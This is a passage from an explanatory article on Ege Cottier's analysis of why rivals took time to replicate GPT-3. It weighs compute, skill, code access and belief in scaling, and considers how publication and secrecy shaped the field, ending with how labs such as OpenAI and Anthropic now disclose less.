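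In a later reply to a reader, Cottier said that utilisation had risen from a reported 21% for GPT-3 to 47% for OPT-175B. The faster chips and higher utilisation would together make training 5.6 times cheaper, which accounts for most of the fall in cost. OpenAI's paper doesn't give enough detail to check the 21%. If that figure leaves out repeated work, it should be compared with Meta's 35%, and the gain from utilisation shrinks from 2.2 to 1.7 times.

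Comparing two programs on the same chip better separates the effect of software from that of hardware. In September 2020, Microsoft's DeepSpeed ran a 180-billion-parameter model on V100s at up to 39% of the chips' peak speed. If OpenAI reached only 21%, DeepSpeed would have cut the cost of GPT-3's final run from $12 million to about $6.5 million on the same hardware. Moving to A100s at the same utilisation would then have cut it to $2.6 million. By this estimate, newer chips made training 2.5 times cheaper and better software made it 1.9 times cheaper, though Microsoft's figure comes from a short speed test. The remaining gap between $2.6 million and $1.7 million is small compared with the uncertainty in the $12 million estimate.

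Zhang and colleagues estimate a similar ratio for carbon footprint, with OPT-175B's a seventh of GPT-3's. They credit both their code and Nvidia's latest chips, but don't say how much each contributed.

The smaller team is harder to explain, because the numbers partly reflect how generously each lab gave credit. Cottier counted the people whom each paper credits with building the model or testing it on the main benchmarks. But Meta also had less to do, since OpenAI had already shown that the design worked and written the tests and prompts, and Nvidia had written the code for splitting layers. Cottier thinks that by May 2022 a typical replication needed about ten people, with an interval of 4 to 20.

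### What held rivals back most

Cottier ranks access to compute first among the obstacles. In his model of an average project, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (interval 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text (7 to 97). EleutherAI is the best example of a group held back by compute. Its members wanted to copy GPT-3 from the start and had suitable code by 2021, but training a model of that size on its 96 GPUs would have taken about fourteen months.

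Yet a large bill does not prove that money was the main obstacle. As Cottier acknowledges, qualified engineers can be almost impossible to hire even when salaries are a small part of the budget. Computing power also does not explain the order in which companies finished. AI21 Labs had reportedly raised $34.5 million in total but trained its model about seven months before Meta. Google had far more computing power than AI21 but finished PaLM about five months after AI21 finished its model.

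Google's delay is the main evidence that belief in scaling mattered most. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the resources for a model like GPT-3 even before OpenAI did, but that building one might not have been a priority. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind lacked little except insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. Belief in scaling explains when a rich company started, but not how long it then took or whether a poorer group could follow. EleutherAI, for example, also believed firmly in scaling but stopped at 20 billion parameters.

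Training records suggest that tacit skill mattered. The Tsinghua team had the GPT-3 paper and both free packages, yet more than thirty of its trials failed. A researcher at an AI safety lab told Cottier that a team needs enough compute to train the model several times, "since the first try will probably not work". But lack of skill usually only delayed teams by weeks or months. Meta, BigScience and Tsinghua all had serious failures, and each had a finished model within ten months of its first one.

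But these are the teams that succeeded. Only one of Cottier's nine case studies, GPT-NeoX-20B, was a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3. When he asked Connor Leahy about others, Leahy mentioned two, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Russian bank Sber and a 6.8-billion-parameter Japanese model, neither of which came close. A company that gave up on a diverging training run had little reason to announce it. PanGu-α may be a partial example, since Cottier thinks it about equally likely that its developers ran out of time, ran out of money or met a technical problem they could not solve.

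This bias probably hides failures of skill more than shortages of money. It is obvious why a group that can't afford the chips never starts, but a group that has the chips and can't keep the training run stable fails in private. A study of published models will therefore tend to understate how important skill was.

Lack of access to code is the least likely to have been the main obstacle, because most teams had it. Half of the twelve followers used Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed, and AI21's white paper has only four authors, who could hardly have written both packages from scratch in the time. But DeepSpeed could combine all three kinds of parallelism from September 2020, so a lack of code does not explain why most of its users finished one or two years later. The two earliest followers used neither package.

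A lack of compute is therefore the best explanation for what held EleutherAI back, and a lack of belief for what held Google back. Skill probably mattered most for teams that had the chips and the will to train a model this large but little experience at that size. A larger budget could make up for some of that inexperience by paying for more failed attempts.

### What withholding would have changed

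An input that everyone can download doesn't delay any lab, however much the lab depends on it. Which disclosures mattered most is therefore a separate question, and the answer differs from lab to lab.

Google and DeepMind saved time mainly because of the GPT-3 result itself, which Cottier estimates sped up their scaling by about six months. Both companies could choose their own learning rates and write their own code without published materials. Cottier is 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more after a model speeds up the leading developers by at most a month.

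Losing Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed would have hurt small teams most. AI21, BigScience and Tsinghua built their training on these packages, and EleutherAI's earlier attempt to write its own code on a Google library had produced only small models. Meta already had its own software for dividing a model's data among GPUs, so it would have needed to write only the tensor-parallel part. BigScience would also have lost the help of the packages' developers, who had reason to support a project that used their software.

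Without OpenAI's table of settings, most teams that followed would have had to run more tests, using perhaps a tenth of their compute. That would have been a modest amount for Microsoft or Naver, but a more serious problem for EleutherAI, which had no spare GPUs to search for good settings.

DeepMind's March 2022 formula for choosing a model's size saved more than any of these settings, cutting the compute needed for a GPT-3 equivalent by two-thirds. Cottier estimates that the final run would then cost about $960,000 on rented chips, or $290,000 for a lab with its own. This saving was larger than the one from better software, and it came from a few numbers in a paper. The formula was published too late for nearly all the models in the table to use it.

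Delaying publication has some of the same effects as secrecy. Cottier thinks OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier, in about March 2021. If DeepMind had done so, Gopher's lower clipping limit and the advice to keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters would have been public before Meta and BigScience began their large runs. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code and weights to slow the spread of things that could cause harm, but the paper's delay also kept advice on stability from other labs.

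### The forecast of more secrecy

In all nine of Cottier's case studies, the developers published most or all of the architecture and training settings. Five kept their training code private, and only EleutherAI released its complete training text. Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less on average in the following years. He expected them to protect their technical lead and commercial secrets, avoid the attention of regulators and limit misuse.

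When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training method. In 2025 it released the weights of its two gpt-oss models and described their design in some detail, but these were not its strongest models. Its February 2026 announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex gives no example of a training fault that its AI agent found.

The clearest recent example is Anthropic, which was not one of Cottier's three. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished company data when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential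 information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's 2020 paper had given rivals that kind of help by printing the learning rates of eight models.

The GPT-3 paper presented a model to other researchers, while METR's assessment concerns the pace of a company's internal work, which few labs would have described in 2020 either. Anthropic also showed outsiders far more than it let them publish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the company shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic had also redacted parts of a report on sabotage risks in 2025, and the outside reviewers judged those cuts justified on balance.

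The forecast has held up for the leading companies, although some now tell evaluators things they keep from competitors. Cottier also predicted that other developers would respond to this secrecy by publishing more, and would keep doing so for at least five years. That has held so far too. Hugging Face described the failures of its SmolLM3 run at book length in 2025, and the developers of the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon reported in 2026 how often they had to return to an earlier checkpoint. A newcomer can still learn a good deal about how training goes wrong, but mostly from teams behind the leading companies.
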